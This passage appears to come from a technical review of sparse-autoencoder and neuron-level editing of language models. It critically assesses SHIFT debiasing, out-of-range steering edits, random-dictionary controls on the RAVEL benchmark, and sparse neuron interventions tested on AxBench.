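SHIFT raised accuracy on the worst group from 24.4% to 76.0% without using any labelled examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. Retraining used the original data, where gender still predicted every answer, so it rewarded the classifier for using gender again. The retrained classifier's gender accuracy nevertheless fell to 52.0%, which suggests that the edit had removed most of the usable information about gender.

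The comparison with neurons is weaker evidence for sparse dictionaries. Marks and colleagues couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to choose them by hand, so they chose 55 using gender labels from the balanced data, which should have been an advantage. But removing 55 neurons is not equivalent to removing 55 latents, because a latent's atom can point in any direction in a 512-dimensional space, while a neuron covers only one axis. If gender is spread over hundreds of neurons, removing 55 will leave much of it behind, however they are chosen.

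The baselines don't include a dense gender direction, which would be a much stronger baseline than those tested. The training data can't be used to find one, because it contains only male professors and female nurses. The difference in means between the two groups combines the gender and profession directions, and more examples won't separate them. Marks and colleagues excluded standard methods for removing a concept because these need data in which the intended and unintended cues differ.

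An experimenter could get a gender direction from other text, though, such as sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" and involve no professions. Projecting that direction out of the activations before retraining the classifier would take less effort than inspecting 67 latents. It might also work well, since Joshi and colleagues found that a linear probe trained with labels recovered gender and profession very well from the same dataset.

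The argument for SHIFT is that a person who had never suspected gender would still notice a long list of latents for female names and pronouns. That is an advantage over a dense direction, but this experiment doesn't fully test it, because Marks and colleagues put the gender cue in the data themselves and knew what to look for. The test would be more convincing if the person inspecting the latents didn't know which cue the data contained.

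The edit also depended on dozens of latents, because gender showed up in separate latents for names, pronouns and other words, at several points in the model. Splitting and absorption would both produce this pattern. SHIFT still works in this case because a person can remove every relevant latent on the list. Zeroing only the latent that best matched gender would probably have left most of the problem in place.

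Later work suggests that the result doesn't depend on one small model, although the choice of dictionary matters. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on three language models. Its method for finding the important latents, CircuitLasso, did about as well as SHIFT or slightly better with fewer latents, and kept gender accuracy near 50%. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general-purpose SAE with one specialised for rare concepts, which raised accuracy on the worst group by 12.5%. That test used labels from the balanced data to choose the latents, so it is better evidence about the dictionary than about how well SHIFT works without such labels.

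### Edits that leave the normal range

Zeroing a latent is a relatively mild edit because most latents are already zero on most tokens. The image-model edits that Cassano and colleagues tested were much stronger. They multiplied latents by a negative number, which often gave activations lengths outside the normal range.

If an atom of length one has a latent value of 5, and the rest of the activation has length 10 and is at right angles to the atom, the whole activation has length $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2} \approx 11.2$. Zeroing the latent reduces this length to 10. Multiplying the latent by $-5$ changes its value to $-25$ and increases the length to about 26.9, which the model may never have produced on its own. Later layers could then behave strangely even if the atom's direction is exactly right.

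A large multiple of a dense vector does the same thing, so nothing in this example is specific to sparse dictionaries. The contrast with SHIFT suggests that knowing a latent's current value helps mainly when an experimenter uses it to limit the edit. The task may also matter, since an image generator has to preserve the rest of the picture while a classifier only has to get one answer right.

Limiting an edit can make it less effective. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also steered feedback on programming exercises toward six levels of thinking, from "remember" to "create". One version of their method penalized moving the code far from where it started. Without steering, the model's feedback was heavily skewed toward "evaluate", and with the penalty it mostly stayed there. GPT-4o judged that 80.2% of answers hit the target when the target was "evaluate", but only 3.3% did when it was "create".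 The average over the six levels was 18.3% with the penalty and 25.4% without it. Always answering at one level would score 16.7%, so the method hardly steered at all with the penalty and didn't steer very well without it.

### Factual edits with random dictionaries

A successful edit with an SAE doesn't show that the learned atoms were responsible. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some combination of random ones might have worked just as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by training SAEs in which some parts stay at or near their random starting values.

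The editing test, RAVEL, asks whether an experimenter can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, the edit might have to move Paris to Japan while leaving the model's belief that people there speak French. The procedure encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies some of Tokyo's latent values into Paris's code, and decodes the result. If $S$ is the set of copied latents, the rebuilt activation changes by

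$$\sum_{i \in S}\left(z_i^{\text{Tokyo}} - z_i^{\text{Paris}}\right) w_i .$$

A mask trained on labelled examples selects the latents in $S$. The overall score averages one score for changing the target fact and another for preserving the other facts.

The experiment used 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs with at least 160 latents active per token:

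| Dictionary | What stays random | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen atoms | Each atom keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | 0.73, rising to 0.78 with 320 active |
| Frozen atoms | All atoms | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | All encoder rows | 0.63 with 160 active |

"Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders" concludes that effective editing is possible even with atoms frozen as random directions, but its results support a weaker conclusion. An edit that did nothing would preserve every other fact and leave the target unchanged, for an average score of about 0.5. Copying every latent would score about the same, because it would change the target but also the other facts. Measured from 0.5, the trained dictionary gains 0.22 to 0.24 and the frozen one gains 0.07 to 0.12. Learning the atoms therefore clearly helps, though fully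 random atoms achieve between a third and a half of the improvement.

The soft-frozen dictionary matches the trained one, but its atoms aren't really random. A cosine of 0.8 with their starting direction allows a turn of 37 degrees, although Shi and colleagues describe them as barely moving. Even an atom that starts at right angles to a useful direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. If the starting directions are spread evenly, the nearest of 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions starts with a cosine of about 0.10 to any given feature and can reach about 0.68. That is substantial learning, though still well short of the 0.90 that studies of planted features usually count as recovery.

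The control therefore shows that RAVEL can't distinguish a dictionary of accurate atoms from one of fairly rough approximations. This makes sense because the mask is trained with labels and the edit can combine any number of latents. A weighted sum of several atoms might point along the country direction even if no single atom does. RAVEL tests whether a *supervised combination* of latents can make a clean edit, while the case for sparse dictionaries usually rests on individual latents.

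These controls also score about as well as trained dictionaries on the measures usually used to choose a latent. In an automated test of how well a written description predicts when a latent is active, soft-frozen latents scored 0.88 and fully trained ones 0.90. At one sparsity level, the best single latent for detecting a concept had the same accuracy (0.70) with frozen atoms as with trained ones. A clear label and accurate detection are therefore weak evidence that a latent's atom is a feature of the network.

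These experiments began with the observation that SAE training reduces the loss quickly while the atoms stay near their starting directions. If that is typical, dictionaries that share a random start may agree so well partly because neither run moved its atoms very far.

### Sparse edits in the neuron basis

Another control edits individual neurons instead of using a learned dictionary. A vector that changes one latent usually changes thousands of neurons slightly. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for large changes to a few neurons spread over several layers. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers that an attention head outputs before the model projects them into the residual stream.

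Like a difference in means, their method first computes each neuron's average change in activation between prompts with ten worked examples of a task and prompts with none. It multiplies this change by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the correct answer and keeps the neurons with the largest products. An optimiser then repeatedly adjusts which neurons to change and by how much, to raise the probability of the correct answer.

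The tasks were simple ones, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list. The table gives average accuracy without examples in the prompt. Each range covers two groups of six tasks, in two models for the dense vectors and three for the rest:

| Edit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 to 0.28 |
| Dense function vector, best layer | 0.33 to 0.63 |
| 64 neurons, without repeated adjustment | 0.53 to 0.74 |
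| 64 neurons, full method | 0.86 to 0.98 |

Sixty-four neurons are fewer than 0.1% of those available. The neuron edits clearly outperform function vectors, which are dense directions built from the average outputs of selected attention heads, but the editing method also used an optimiser and the correct answers, and could freely choose layers. Without repeated adjustment, the advantage shrinks to between 0.09 and 0.22, so most of it comes from optimisation. The fairest dense comparison would be a vector optimised for the same goal.

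The method was also tested on open-ended text in AxBench. It performed about as well as recent dense methods when it edited 1,024 neurons, and it matched the older dense baselines with only 64. SAE latents had done worse than those baselines in the original AxBench comparison.

Editing a few neurons typically makes a dense change to the residual stream. When the model projects a head's output into the residual stream, each neuron contributes a multiple of one fixed, typically dense vector, a column of the model's weights. Changing 64 neurons therefore adds multiples of 64 such vectors at various layers. One could regard these columns as a dictionary that every transformer already contains and that needs no training. On this view, Ernst and colleagues found that a small selection from this dictionary can steer the model very well.

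This does not necessarily conflict with SHIFT, where removing 55 neurons worked badly, because SHIFT tried to remove a cue rather than produce a behaviour. Finding a few neurons that strongly influence a behaviour can be enough to produce it, but removing a cue means dealing with every place where it is available. If the cue is spread over many neurons, it will still be available after a few are removed. The case for learned dictionaries may therefore be stronger for removal than for steering.

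The neuron edits may be only partly specific to their target concepts. Across 150 concepts on Gemma 2 9B, ranging from grammar to personal struggles, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the 256-neuron edits. A typical edit therefore shares at least a quarter of its neurons with most of the others. These shared neurons may do something general, such as making the model bring a topic into its answer. Edits for related concepts overlapped more than edits for unrelated ones, so the remaining neurons carry some information about the particular concept.

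AxBench would detect neuron edits that made the text less fluent or less relevant, but Ernst and colleagues don't separately measure changes to behaviour outside the target. Their results show that changing only a few coordinates doesn't require a learned dictionary. Editing the atoms of a good dictionary might still have smaller side effects than editing 64 well-chosen neurons, but nobody has yet compared the two at the same target effect with the same measure of side effects.
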